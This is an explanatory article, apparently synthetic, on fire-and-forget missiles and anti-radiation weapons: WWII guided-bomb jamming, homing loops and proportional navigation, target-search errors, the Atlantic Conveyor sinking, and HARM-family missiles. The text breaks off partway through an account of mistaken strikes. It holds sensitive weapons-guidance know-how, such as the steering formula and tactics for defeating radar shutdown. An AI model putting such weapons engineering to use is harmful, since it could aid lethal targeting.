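# Fire-and-Forget Missiles and Anti-Radar Loitering Munitions: How Weapons Came to Finish Attacks Without an Operator Link

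## What problem were self-guiding weapons built to solve?

A self-guiding weapon finishes its attack without any signal from the people who launched it. It carries a seeker, a sensor and processor that detect a target and guide the weapon to it. Self-guiding weapons include fire-and-forget missiles, which need no input after launch; anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's radio emissions; and loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy, an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. The first such guided missile used in combat was the Bat, an American glide bomb, in April 1945.

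Engineers had several reasons to build weapons that worked without a radio signal. One was that an enemy could jam the signal, but that was probably not the first reason.

### The operator link

The alternative to a seeker is an operator link, the signal through which a person steers, corrects or calls off a weapon after launch. The link carries steering commands to the weapon. The receiver in a German radio-guided bomb of 1943 picked up two audio tones, of 1,000 and 1,500 cycles per second, alternating about ten times a second. The dominant tone determined whether the bomb turned left or right, and a second, higher pair moved it up or down, according to C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine. A link can also carry information back to the operator. In the American GB-4 glide bomb, a television camera in the nose sent the operator a picture to steer by, according to a survey for the Army Air Forces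 by Dryden, Pickering and colleagues (1946). An operator can also call off an attack on a ship by steering the bomb into the sea.

Link denial, the loss of that signal, has four usual causes, of which only jamming is hostile. A transmitter on the same frequency can block the weapon's receiver or feed it false commands. Lutz (1944), in *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems*, written for the US Naval Research Laboratory, preferred false commands because blocking works only while the jammer stays on frequency, whereas a short burst of false steering can throw a bomb so far off course that the operator needs time to correct it.

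Distance weakens both the signal and the operator's view. The US Navy gave up on Robin, an early television bomb, because of its camera's poor resolution and its signal's limited strength and range (Pedersen, 2009, *Family Tree & History of the ASM-N-2 BAT Glide Bomb*). Hills and the curve of the earth also block the signal, because most such links use radio frequencies that travel more or less in straight lines. A crew that wants to stay hidden may have to keep radio silence, because the enemy can detect its transmissions. Allied listeners picked up German control signals from more than 100 miles away.

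### Five ways to guide a weapon

*Missile Control and Guidance Systems*, a chapter in the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes eight basic guidance systems. Five are ways of flying to a known place. The other three are command, beam riding (closely related to command, with the missile keeping itself inside a radar or laser beam) and homing. There are three kinds of homing.

| Family | How the weapon steers | What it needs from outside after launch |
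|---|---|---|
| Command | An operator or computer tracks weapon and target and sends corrections | A working link and continued tracking |
| Semi-active homing | The seeker follows radar or laser energy that a separate source bounces off the target | A beam on the target |
| Active homing | The weapon carries its own transmitter and follows the echo | Nothing, once the seeker has locked on |
| Passive homing | The seeker follows heat, light or radio waves coming from the target | Nothing from the launcher, but the target must stand out from its background |
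| Fixed coordinates | An autopilot flies to a place set before launch | Nothing, or satellite navigation signals |

The last row shows that building a weapon that needed no operator link was never hard in itself. Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket flew on autopilots, so the Allies had no control signal to jam, but both weapons were inaccurate. Dryden's survey puts the circular probable error, the radius within which half the shots land, at about 5 miles for a V-1 fired from 130 miles away and 10 miles for a V-2 fired from 200. They could hit London but had almost no chance of hitting a ship. Satellite navigation has since removed most of the inaccuracy, but guiding a weapon to set coordinates is still little use against a moving target. Naval Gazing's *Missile Guidance* (2021), a primer on a naval history blog, treats this as the method's one real drawback.

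Homing avoids this problem because the seeker measures the target itself, and the measurements improve as the weapon closes in. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, therefore ranks it as the most accurate form of guidance. Each kind has a drawback, though. In semi-active homing, whoever points the beam chooses the target, so there is no doubt about what the missile is following, but the beam usually has to stay on the target throughout the flight. An active seeker frees the launcher, but its transmitter adds cost and weight, so designers usually save it for the last stretch, after another method has brought the missile close. A passive seeker emits nothing and so gives no warning, but it does not work against a target that blends into its surroundings.

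When the seeker finds its target matters as much as how it does so. With lock-on before launch, a person fixes the seeker on one object and then fires. With lock-on after launch, the seeker finds its target during flight, within an area and a target class (such as air-defence radars) that people set beforehand. Earlier seekers could not lock on after launch. As late as 1997, a NATO working group wrote in AGARD's *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* that, apart from some cheap submunitions of limited performance, mainly expensive stand-off missiles found targets for themselves.

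### Jamming the German bombs, 1943–44

The first clear case of link denial involved two German anti-ship weapons. The Hs 293 was a small rocket-boosted glide bomb for attacking merchant ships and light escorts. The Fritz X was an armour-piercing bomb dropped from around 20,000 feet onto heavy warships. Both used the same radio system, which the bomb aimer operated with a small joystick (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*).

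Accounts disagree on when German guided bombs entered combat. Cox (2018) writes in *Fritz X* that guided bombs fell on Sicilian ports in July 1943, at first without much success. Price dates the first use of the Hs 293 to 25 August, against a British anti-submarine group in the Bay of Biscay. Dryden's survey gives 1 October, which looks like a mistake, since C.I.C. also describes Hs 293 attacks in August. On 9 September, two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma* on its way to Allied ports, killing 1,393 men. Over the following week, Fritz X hits off Salerno severely damaged the British battleship *Warspite* and two cruisers.

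The first Allied jammers worked on the wrong frequencies, and by C.I.C.'s account they improved morale but had no effect on the bombs. Two American destroyer escorts, *Frederick C. Davis* and *Herbert C. Jones*, sailed for the Mediterranean with receivers to search for the bombs' actual signal. During attacks on convoys in November 1943, they found it at 48–50 MHz and recorded a sample, which the laboratories used to design better equipment. By the Anzio landings in late January 1944, both ships carried one-kilowatt jammers. A bomb usually flew for less than a minute, so the operators trained to find its signal and jam it within fifteen seconds.

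C.I.C. estimates that nearly half the bombs launched around Salerno, before any effective jamming, were hits or damaging near misses. Off southern France in August 1944, when more than sixty ships carried jammers, about twenty bombs produced only one hit.

The jammers probably don't deserve credit for all of that. Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4* records that the two escorts at Anzio jammed more than a hundred signals, yet Hs 293s still sank the cruiser *Spartan* and the destroyer *Janus*. Lutz, writing in March 1944, doubted the earlier success stories from low-powered sets because so many Hs 293s had proved defective that a sailor could easily see one fall out of control and assume it had been jammed. Allied fighters also did much to stop the attacks. The bomber had to fly straight and level while its bomb was in the air, and losses to fighters drove one German unit out of the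 Anzio fighting and, off Normandy, soon ended the glide-bombing campaign. Even C.I.C., whose subject was the jamming effort, gives vulnerability to jamming as only one probable reason the attacks stopped after 19 August 1944. The figures are not enough to separate the jammers' effect from the fighters'.

The Germans seem to have responded to the jamming by trying to protect the control link, which their bombs still needed. Lutz reported far more control signals in the air than visible bombs, and suspected that German crews were switching on many transmitters at once to hide the live one.

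### The Bat, and why the link went

The Bat was a plywood-and-steel glider that carried a 1,000-pound bomb and had its own radar in the nose. The operator selected a target and locked the seeker onto it before release. The bomb then followed the radar echo, and the crew had no further part in the attack. NIST, the US standards institute whose predecessor built the Bat, describes it as the first fully automated guided missile used in combat. This is true if one excludes the V-1 and V-2 because they could not sense a target.

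The Bat's combat record was thin. The first attempt, on 23 April 1945 at Balikpapan harbour in Borneo, failed because two bombs were defective, according to the squadron's war diary, which Pacific Wrecks reproduces. Pedersen counts only one bomb, dropped blind. Five days later, Bats sank two small freighters in the same harbour, while another homed on the strongest echo it received, which came from an oil tank at a refinery that its Dutch owners had asked the Navy to spare. On 27 May, a Bat wrecked the bow of the Japanese escort ship *Aguni* and killed 34 men. The airmen claimed to have sunk a destroyer, but the ship reached Pusan stern first under its own power, according to Pacific Wrecks' *Aguni*. The Navy's announcement that December, reported in *Controlled by Radar*, credited the weapon with destroying many tons of Japanese shipping, which seems exaggerated.

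The original problem behind the Bat, according to Pedersen, was German submarines off the American coast. Noisy patrol aircraft could not approach them undetected, so the Navy wanted a weapon it could release from a distance. It also tried a radio-controlled glider, Dragon, but abandoned it because a crew that stayed to guide the weapon accurately would have come under anti-aircraft fire. The dates suggest that jamming did not prompt the Bat, since its semi-active forerunner, Pelican, first flew in March 1942, seventeen months before the Hs 293 appeared and almost two years before the Allies had good jammers against it.

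Hugh Dryden, who led the Bat's development team, wrote his part of the 1946 survey in April 1945 and dated it the day of the Bat's first combat drop. He attributed the poor German results to a lack of air superiority and the limits of steering by eye. His explanation did not include jamming. He favored radar homing because it worked at night and through fog.

Jamming did motivate one offshoot of the programme. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at a projected image of the target, so that their pecks would steer a Pelican, and persuaded the Navy that the birds were a guidance system no enemy could jam. The concern rightly covered radar as well as television, because a radar seeker is itself a radio receiver and can be jammed even when the weapon has no operator link. Pedersen judges that the Bat's seeker was easy to jam.

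Of the other motives, survival of the launching crew has the best evidence. Dragon was dropped because it left its crew too exposed, and the German bombers suffered because crew survival was neglected. A soldier guiding an anti-tank missile must still keep the sight on the target while under fire. The second motive is range. An operator cannot aim by eye at a ship beyond the horizon, but a seeker travels with the weapon and can start searching when it gets there. The third is the number of targets a launcher can attack at once. Under semi-active homing, this is limited by the number of beams it can point, although some systems raise the limit by switching the beam on late in the flight. AGARD's working group saw active radar seekers replacing semi-active ones because of the constraints the older method put on the launching platform.

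None of these three motives depends on an enemy jammer. Even with a perfectly secure radio link in 1943, the bomber would still have flown straight and level under fire, and its bomb aimer would still have steered only one bomb at a time and been unable to see through cloud. Good jamming strengthens the case for removing the link, and against a capable enemy it may settle the matter. But removing the link also removes the operator's positive identification of the target, an advantage that AGARD's group credited to television guidance over a link.

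### What people still decide

A weapon without an operator link still leaves decisions to people. There are three to distinguish, because a weapon can leave one of them to people but not another.

One decision is which single object to attack. The Fritz X bomb aimer chose a particular ship, and so did a Bat operator who locked on before release. The seeker can follow a different object from the one the crew means to hit, as with the refinery tank.

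People can also choose a class of target and an area. Moth, another relative of the Bat, carried a receiver that its users could tune to enemy radar frequencies, and was meant to glide down the signal to its source. Its users would choose the frequency and the release point, but the radar it struck would depend on what was transmitting at the time. The Navy cancelled Moth, but the Army Air Forces went on to develop their own version.

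The last choice is whether to keep the power to call off the attack. A Fritz X bomb aimer kept it for as long as the link held, while a Bat crew gave it up at release, even though both had picked out one ship. Operators did not always use this power well. Off Anzio, an operator-steered Hs 293 sank the hospital ship *St David*. This power also doesn't depend on the other two choices. A weapon can search for any member of a target class and still carry a link through which someone can stop it. Blocking that link removes the last human decision after launch.

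## How does a fire-and-forget missile complete an attack on its own?

A fire-and-forget missile repeats a short cycle of measuring and steering until it hits whatever its seeker is tracking. The US military calls the full sequence from detection to strike a kill chain, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The steering is old and well understood, and most recorded problems occur earlier in the sequence, when the seeker locks onto an object.

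### The homing loop

The loop starts with detection. The sensor collects energy from the scene ahead, and the processor picks out something that differs from its background, such as a warm engine against cool ground or a strong radar echo against the sea. What stands out depends on the waveband. The earliest heat-seeking air-to-air missiles worked only from behind the target. Cooled detectors at longer wavelengths made such missiles much more sensitive, although AGARD notes that their range against an oncoming aircraft stayed short.

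The seeker then has to keep tracking the target. In the classic arrangement, the sensor sits on gimbals, pivoting mounts that motors can turn independently of the missile's body. When the target drifts from the centre of the sensor's view, the receiver measures how far it has moved and the motors turn the sensor to re-centre it. Gyroscopes cancel out the missile's pitching and yawing, which may be much faster than the target's apparent motion.

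Tracking also provides the measurement needed for steering, which is how fast the line of sight turns. The line of sight is the straight line from missile to target. Since the motors keep the sensor pointing along it, the two turn at roughly the same rate. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) describes one source of error in this measurement. The missile's nose cover bends incoming radio waves slightly, so the target appears a little away from its true direction.

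The missile then steers by moving its fins or firing small thrusters. This changes its position relative to the target, and the seeker measures again. Because the missile keeps correcting its course, it can tolerate errors in individual measurements, an unexpected turn by the target, and even a slower response to its controls than the designers assumed.

### Proportional navigation

The simplest steering rule, called pursuit, is to point the missile at the target all the time. AGARD's group considered it effective against stationary targets, though wind pushes the missile off line. Against a moving target, it tends to end in a chase from behind, because the missile always heads for where the target is now.

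Most homing missiles use some version of proportional navigation instead. Sailors know the idea behind it: if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. For a missile, a collision is the aim. If the range is shrinking and the line of sight is not turning, the missile can carry on as it is. If the line of sight is turning, the missile is going to miss, and it has to accelerate sideways until the turning stops. The rule for how hard to accelerate is:

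commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × line-of-sight rate

The acceleration acts at right angles to the line of sight. The line-of-sight rate is in radians per second, and N is a constant the designers choose. Palumbo and colleagues show that N must be greater than 2 for the steering to be stable. Suppose N is 4, the missile is closing at 600 metres per second, and the line of sight is turning at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second. The commanded acceleration is then 4 × 600 × 0.01 = 24 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. As the missile responds, the line of sight turns more slowly and the commanded acceleration shrinks.

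The formula includes closing speed because a faster approach leaves less time to correct the same angular drift. A radar seeker can calculate this speed from the Doppler shift of the echo. Infrared seekers have difficulty measuring it, and some missiles receive the figure by radio during flight, so even this guidance loop sometimes depends on a link.

Proportional navigation has lasted because it needs little information about the target. It was the basis of most homing guidance until the 1980s, when small, cheap microprocessors made more elaborate rules practical, such as ones that select the direction of approach.

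The guidance equation uses closing speed and line-of-sight rate, neither of which identifies the target. They are the same kinds of number for a tank, a tractor or the refinery tank that a Bat hit at Balikpapan. A guidance loop that works perfectly will therefore hit the wrong object as accurately as the right one. Whether the missile hits the right one depends on how the seeker came to follow a particular object.

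### When a person picks the object

With lock-on before launch, a person picks the target. The gunner of a Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, frames one vehicle in a thermal sight, waits for the seeker to lock on, and fires. The gunner can then take cover. *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, by Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester, lists several ways to communicate the chosen target to the missile, including a crosshair or box on a video picture and a digital message specifying where the seeker should point.

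Locking on before launch limits the range, because the seeker has to detect the target from the launcher even if the motor could carry the missile further. The launcher may also have to expose itself before firing. Early versions of Maverick, an American air-to-ground missile, had a narrow field of view, so a pilot flying low might have to climb into view of the defenders and turn almost straight at the target. A later infrared version removed that restriction because a targeting pod on the aircraft could point the missile's seeker.

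Designers accepted these drawbacks partly to save money. DeMeis (1984), in *Fire-and-forget tactical missiles*, reported that Maverick would have cost even more if it had not locked on before launch. A former Air Force general told him that Wasp, another missile, which the Air Force had cancelled, was too expensive partly because of its ability to lock on to a tank after launch.

### When the seeker finds the object

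With lock-on after launch, the crew gives the missile the target's predicted position. The missile flies there using its own gyroscopes and accelerometers, and then its seeker begins to search for the target.

According to St. John and Hester, this method is better when the target is beyond the seeker's range or when bringing the launcher into view would be too dangerous. It also suits an area full of targets, provided the rules of engagement do not require anyone to confirm the target before launch. Commanders and lawyers decide whether to require that confirmation, and a better seeker does not remove the requirement.

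People still set limits on the search. According to NavSource, a naval history site, a ship's crew programmed Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile, to fly out on a bearing and could add a minimum or expected range to the target. The crew also chose the class of target by firing an anti-ship missile.

The predicted position is never quite right. An error along the line of sight only changes the time of impact, but an error across it causes a miss unless the missile corrects it. The seeker has to search the area where the target might be, which St. John and Hester call an "error basket". To measure this area, they simulated Longbow, a radar-guided anti-tank system that already locked on after launch. They ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of conditions.

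The large errors came from the sensor that first measured the target's position and speed, and from the time that passed before the seeker could take over. The missile's own navigation added little error, even on flights of 15 kilometres. Slight instability in an optical sensor made a stationary vehicle appear to move, so the missile received a false speed and searched in the wrong place. Engineers could fix this for stationary targets by setting their speed to zero, but that fix would not work for moving ones. St. John and Hester concluded that hitting a moving target at very long range requires either a long-range seeker or a new report on the target during the flight.

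AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile for use beyond visual range, carries its own radar. Its predecessor, Sparrow, relied on semi-active homing because it dated from the 1950s, when a transmitter and receiver of adequate performance would not fit in the missile. AMRAAM flies the first stretch on inertial guidance. If the target turns during this stretch, the launching aircraft can send the missile a new target position through the aircraft's radar. Near the expected meeting point, the missile turns on its seeker and homes on the target without help.

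DeMeis fairly described AMRAAM as "fire-and-sometimes-forget". In a close fight, the missile can use its own seeker from the start. At long range, the pilot can keep sending updates, or turn away early and leave the seeker a larger area to search. AMRAAM falls between the two lock-on modes because a person usually selects one aircraft and the link helps the seeker find it, but the seeker makes the final lock in flight.

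An operator may be able to correct a missile's course over a link but not stop the missile. Lipton (2023) writes in the *New York Times* that homing munitions such as AMRAAM generally cannot be recalled after firing.

### Searching for a ship

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to reach a ship's last known position and receives no updates on the way. If the ship can make 30 knots, it could by then be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 707 square nautical miles. If there is on average one other ship per 200 square nautical miles, a seeker that searches the whole area may meet three or four wrong ships.

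If the missile attacks the first ship it detects, it has a poor chance of hitting the intended one. If the other ships are placed at random and every ship in the circle is equally likely to be detected first, that chance is (1 − e^−m)/m, where m is the average number of other ships in the circle. When m is 3.5, the chance is about 27%.

| Time since the target's last known position | Radius of the circle (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships expected | Chance that the first ship found is the right one |
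|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.5 | 7 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 3.5 | 27% |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 6,362 | 32 | 3% |

The area grows with the square of the time, so old information makes it much larger. The bottom row shows the same 30-minute flight with a report that was already an hour old at launch.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a crew that knows the target's course can have the missile search the most likely part of the circle first. Few ships also turn away at full speed the moment someone fires at them. But the calculation assumes that ships are spread evenly over the sea. Warships sail in groups, often with supply ships, so the wrong ships may be right beside the intended one, and even a three-minute flight may not be short enough to keep the missile from finding one of them.

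### *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft approached the British carrier group and launched two Exocets, French sea-skimming anti-ship missiles, from about 30 miles away. The attack destroyed the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and killed twelve people. Three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters went down with the ship, along with ammunition, food and tents, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament.

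A minister told Parliament the following April that the British ships had fired chaff, a cloud of material that returns a strong radar echo. In this official account, the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

Brooks (2022), a former officer of the ship, gives a fuller account in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, based on the board of inquiry's report, ships' logs and correspondence with witnesses. In his reconstruction, the pilots saw two large ships behind a smaller one on their radar and selected the largest, probably the carrier *Hermes*. The missiles flew towards the target's expected position at about ten miles a minute. Their seekers would have switched on only in the last five miles or so.

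By then the frigate *Ambuscade* had put chaff near the missiles' path, and *Hermes* had turned bow-on, which reduced its echo, and was trailing chaff of its own. *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff launchers. The agreed plan was for it to turn its stern to any missile, but Brooks found that an order from *Hermes* had put it on a course that exposed its side. He suspects the signal was garbled, because the order was to turn *to* a heading of 040, when a turn *of* 40 degrees would have been right. After passing through the chaff, one or both missiles turned towards the larger echo.

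Parts of this account are disputed. The British commander, Admiral Woodward, believed the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*, the first warship they came across. In the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* papers, the catalogue entry for a signal from *Hermes* that evening describes two missiles fired at *Hermes* itself. According to the web history *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk*, there was only one hit, and little is known about the other missile. But none of these accounts describes the pilots choosing *Atlantic Conveyor* as their target.

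The pilots seem to have chosen a particular ship, but they gave the missiles only a flight plan to a place. The seekers were not locked onto the ship before launch, so nothing tied them to it. The chaff may well have saved *Hermes*, but it did not end the attack, because a seeker that loses one echo can find another.

Argentina had little reason to regret the mistake, because *Atlantic Conveyor* was carrying military stores and the commander of the British land forces considered it the most serious loss of the war. But the cargo played no part in the missiles' targeting, and a hospital ship of similar size in the same place could have given much the same radar echo.

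### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy tried to do the same thing at much greater distances. The anti-ship Tomahawk cruise missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. Its operational range was about 250 nautical miles, compared with about 60 for Harpoon. The U.S. Naval Institute gives the land-attack Tomahawk a top cruising speed of 560 miles per hour. At that speed, a 250-nautical-mile flight takes about 31 minutes, so the 30-minute example above is close to a full-range shot.

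Doubts about finding targets predated the missile. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cited the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978, which found that the Navy had a seriously limited ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon. Its ability to identify ships was especially weak. Ships and submarines could not do the job with their own equipment and had to rely on remote sensors and scarce aircraft.

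The Soviet navy dealt with this problem by using aircraft to watch the targets and send updates to the missiles. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020) explains that American submarine doctrine ruled this out because submarines relied on stealth.

The Navy built a reporting network instead. It combined information from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction finders, estimated where each ship had gone since its last report, and passed the result to the firing vessel. In the early 1970s this information was typically several hours old. The finished system usually delivered it in less than an hour, but in that time the target could still have moved anywhere within a large circle.

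The missile made up for some of the error by flying a search pattern, which reduced its useful range to 250 nautical miles, though it had fuel for about 450. It also had a receiver to check for radar emissions typical of the intended ship, but this worked only if the ship's radar was on.

According to the blog Naval Gazing, the Navy's side fired 139 of these missiles in one simulation during the 1980s. Seventeen (12%) hit the intended ship, while the Navy's goal was 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and 61 (44%) hit nothing. About one in ten of the hits was on a neutral ship. The blog credits a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman for most of its account of the targeting systems but gives no specific source for these numbers, so they deserve some caution.

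Whether this counts as failure depends on what the Navy wanted. Half the missiles found a Soviet warship, which was useful if any warship would do, but the weapon was very poor for sinking a particular carrier or cruiser. In peacetime or a limited war, attacking even a few neutral ships would be a serious matter.

The Navy gave up the missile soon after the Cold War and converted the stock to attack targets on land. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, and to how far a fast ship could move during the missile's flight. Naval Gazing puts more weight on the end of the Cold War and suggests that the threat of sudden attack might have been worth more than the hit rate. Neither cites a Navy statement of its reasons. GAO had pointed out in 1981 that nobody had officially approved the mission need for the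 missile and that the threat was relatively low. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because once the Soviet fleet was no longer the main concern, the Navy had even less reason to put up with the targeting problem.

The reporting network proved more useful than the missile. During the blockade of Iraq in 1990–91, the network let the coalition's navies direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels without checking every ship.

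The Navy has since returned to the idea, this time with a link available. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes a new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, as part of a wider modernisation of the missile. DOT&E also reports that current Tomahawks can communicate in flight and that a crew can redirect them to another target. A missile that receives the target's new position ten minutes before it arrives has to search a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles, or about 79 square nautical miles, which is one-ninth of the area in the 30-minute example.

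### Armoured vehicles: submunitions and Brimstone

During the Cold War, NATO planners expected to face long columns of Soviet armour. If nearly every vehicle in an area is an enemy tank, it matters little which one the missile's seeker finds.

Sensor-fuzed submunitions are the simplest form of this. A bomb, shell or rocket releases several of them over an area where the attacker expects to find armoured vehicles. As each one travels over the ground, its sensor scans a small patch below. If the signal matches the pattern set for a vehicle, the warhead fires a metal slug down at it. The submunition has no homing loop because it does not steer towards a target. The American Skeet used an infrared sensor, and its slug could pierce the thin armour above a tank's engine.

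The people who launch such a weapon choose the place and the time, and its designers have already set what counts as a vehicle. Nobody picks an individual vehicle. The main protection for anything else nearby is that the submunition searches a small area for a short time. (The treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some designs.)

Other submunitions do steer. The US Army planned to put six in a rocket, each with a small radar seeker, to attack massed armour tens of kilometres away. In a related project, Assault Breaker, a radar aircraft would guide the carrier missile to the area, and infrared seekers in the submunitions would then take over. Assault Breaker was on hold by 1984 because of its cost. AGARD's group noted that anti-armour weapons that find their own targets tend to depend on a steep approach and on target features that are easy to distinguish. A tank in a field probably has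 such features, but a pickup truck in a town does not.

This is roughly what happened to Brimstone, a British air-launched missile designed to attack armoured columns. The version that entered service in 2005 had a millimetre-wave radar seeker. A crew could fire it at an area, with limits on where the search would begin and end, and the seeker would look for echoes like those of armoured vehicles. In Afghanistan, though, the target was often one vehicle in civilian traffic, chosen because of who was inside, and its radar echo might be no different from that of the car behind it.

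In 2008 the Royal Air Force introduced a dual-mode version, which kept the radar and added semi-active laser homing so that a person could mark the chosen vehicle. The usual explanation is that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, so crews could not use the radar-only missile there.

Laser guidance again required someone to watch the target, which fire-and-forget weapons had made unnecessary. St. John and Hester describe laser guidance as accurate and good at limiting collateral damage, but say it endangers whoever has to watch the target. British crews could accept that risk more easily in Afghanistan, where the enemy had few weapons that could reach a fast jet. In return, the person holding the laser could still move the spot to open ground if a civilian walked into view.

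## How do anti-radiation missiles find radars, and what have they hit by mistake?

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions. A radar has to transmit to work, and its transmissions follow a pattern that few other objects produce, so it is easier to recognise than one car in traffic. Moth, the Bat's cancelled relative, was an early attempt to exploit this. The United States fired a later design, Shrike, in Vietnam. In 1983 it began full production of HARM, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which US forces and their allies still use.

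### Matching a signature

Most radars send out short pulses of radio energy and measure the echoes. The missile's receiver picks up the outgoing pulses and measures their direction, their frequency, how long each one lasts and how many arrive per second. Frequency, pulse length and pulse rate make up the radar's signature, which the processor compares with a stored list. If an entry matches, the missile steers by the measured direction, using the same homing loop as any other seeker.

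People have to compile the list and keep it current. The War Zone, a defence news site, describes a threat library that the Pentagon and the intelligence services maintain using sources that range from espionage to spy-plane flights. Aircraft that hunt radars receive regular updates from it. The U.S. Navy's budget papers also provide for periodic updates to a database for its anti-radiation missiles.

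Each entry must allow for some variation, and it is hard to choose how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one enemy gun radar transmits at 9.1 gigahertz with 1,900 pulses per second, and another at 9.4 gigahertz with 2,300. Two narrow entries will distinguish them and reject most other signals. A single entry broad enough to cover both will also match a friendly radar at 9.2 gigahertz with 2,100 pulses per second. Broad entries help against radars that change their settings or that nobody has measured well, but they produce more false matches.

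A match is evidence that a radar of a listed type is transmitting from a certain direction. If the type is one that guides anti-aircraft missiles, the match is strong evidence of a military object, since civilians have no use for such radars. It is not evidence of who owns the radar, because opposing armies may have bought the same model. A radar also has the same signature beside a block of flats as in an empty field, so the signal carries no information about the people nearby.

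Passive homing has another limitation, which matters once the radar stops transmitting. The receiver measures direction but not distance.

### When the radar switches off

Shrike flew towards the source of radar emissions and exploded near it. It needed the signal throughout its flight, so the crews of anti-aircraft missile batteries learned to switch their radars off when they saw a launch and back on afterwards. Most later changes to anti-radiation missiles were attempts to counter this tactic.

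HARM's designers gave it a top speed of nearly three times that of sound, so that a radar crew has less time to react. They also gave it inertial navigation, so that it can continue towards the radar's last known position if the signal disappears. An earlier American missile, the Standard ARM, already had a form of this memory. How much the memory helps depends on how early the signal stops. During the Kosovo war, Serbian crews transmitted for about 20 seconds at a time, in which a HARM at top speed covers about 20 kilometres. If an aircraft 40 kilometres away fired at the moment the radar came on, the missile would have to fly at least the second half of the way without a signal. An error of one degree in the stored direction would then make it miss by about 350 metres, too far for its 68-kilogram warhead to do much damage to an antenna. The crew of a mobile radar may also have started to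 pack it up by then.

The British ALARM missile, which entered service in 1990, could wait for a radar to come back on. In its loiter mode, it climbed to about 13,000 metres. If the radar shut down, the missile opened a parachute and sank slowly while its seeker kept searching. If a radar then came on, a second motor drove the missile down at it. Radar crews could no longer assume that the danger had passed when nothing exploded. But the parachute gave ALARM only a short wait, while a loitering munition such as Harpy could wait for hours. British aircraft fired 121 ALARMs in the 1991 Gulf War but only six over Kosovo, and Britain retired the missile in 2013.

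The American AARGM, or Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile, adds a second sensor to HARM's rocket motor and warhead. It homes passively at first, then switches on a small millimetre-wave radar to find the parts of the air-defence unit, so it can finish an attack on a radar that has gone silent. It also has satellite navigation, and according to NAVAIR's *AARGM*, a US Navy description of the missile, the crew can define zones where it may strike and zones it must avoid. Shortly before impact it transmits an assessment of the hit, but this doesn't allow people to change the attack.

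These additions also let the missile attack more kinds of target. In February 2024, an American aircraft used one to destroy an attack helicopter on the ground in Yemen. A list of radar signatures is not meant for finding parked helicopters, so the crew probably relied on coordinates, the second sensor or both.

The test record is less impressive than the list of features. Northrop Grumman's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* (2023), the maker's data sheet, says that control over the impact zone prevents collateral damage. *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, a report on an updated version by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes the zones more modestly, as an effort to reduce fratricide. Two of the eight missiles the Navy fired in tests of that version hit nothing of tactical significance, and the reasons are classified. DOT&E also thought the missile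 would probably be ineffective against advanced air defences. The Navy put the updated software into service in July 2017 without completing operational testing. A longer-range version now in production keeps the same basic guidance system.

### What the crew knows at launch

Public descriptions of HARM give it three firing modes. They differ in how much the crew knows about the radar when it fires.

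| What the crew knows | Mode | What selects the radar | When the seeker locks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radar is threatening the aircraft, whose warning receiver has identified its type and direction | Self-protect | The warning receiver, with the crew deciding to fire | Before launch or soon after |
| The missile's own seeker, still under the wing, has just detected a radar | Target of opportunity | The crew, from what the seeker has detected | Before launch |
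| A radar is known or expected to be in a certain place but may not be transmitting | Pre-briefed | The crew sets the place and type, and the missile attacks a match that transmits | After launch, if at all |

Some American F-16s also carry a pod, the HARM Targeting System, that detects radars and passes their details to the missile, so the crew does not have to depend on the missile's seeker.

In self-protect mode, the crew knows that a particular radar threatens its aircraft but may have only seconds to consider whose radar it is. In pre-briefed mode, planners have had much longer to study the area, but the crew fires without any signal to examine. An enemy operator then completes the selection of the target by turning on a radar. If none comes on, the missile has nothing to home on and is probably wasted.

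This last kind of shot is common. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), a study by Benjamin Lambeth for the RAND research institute, found that well over half of the HARM shots in that war were pre-emptive, many of them around Belgrade. NATO crews fired at least 743 HARMs, so at least 372 of the shots were pre-emptive. Lock-on after launch was therefore already routine in 1999, even near a capital city. Nobody seems to have published a count of where the missiles landed when no radar came on.

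### The mistaken strikes

Four well-known mistakes show different ways in which an anti-radiation missile can hit the wrong thing.

The first and deadliest of these mistakes came on 16 April 1972, when two Shrikes from American aircraft struck the American warship USS *Worden* off North Vietnam, killing one sailor and wounding others. A Shrike could follow only radio emissions, so the missiles almost certainly homed in on the ship's own radars. The seeker could not detect that the emissions came from a friendly ship.

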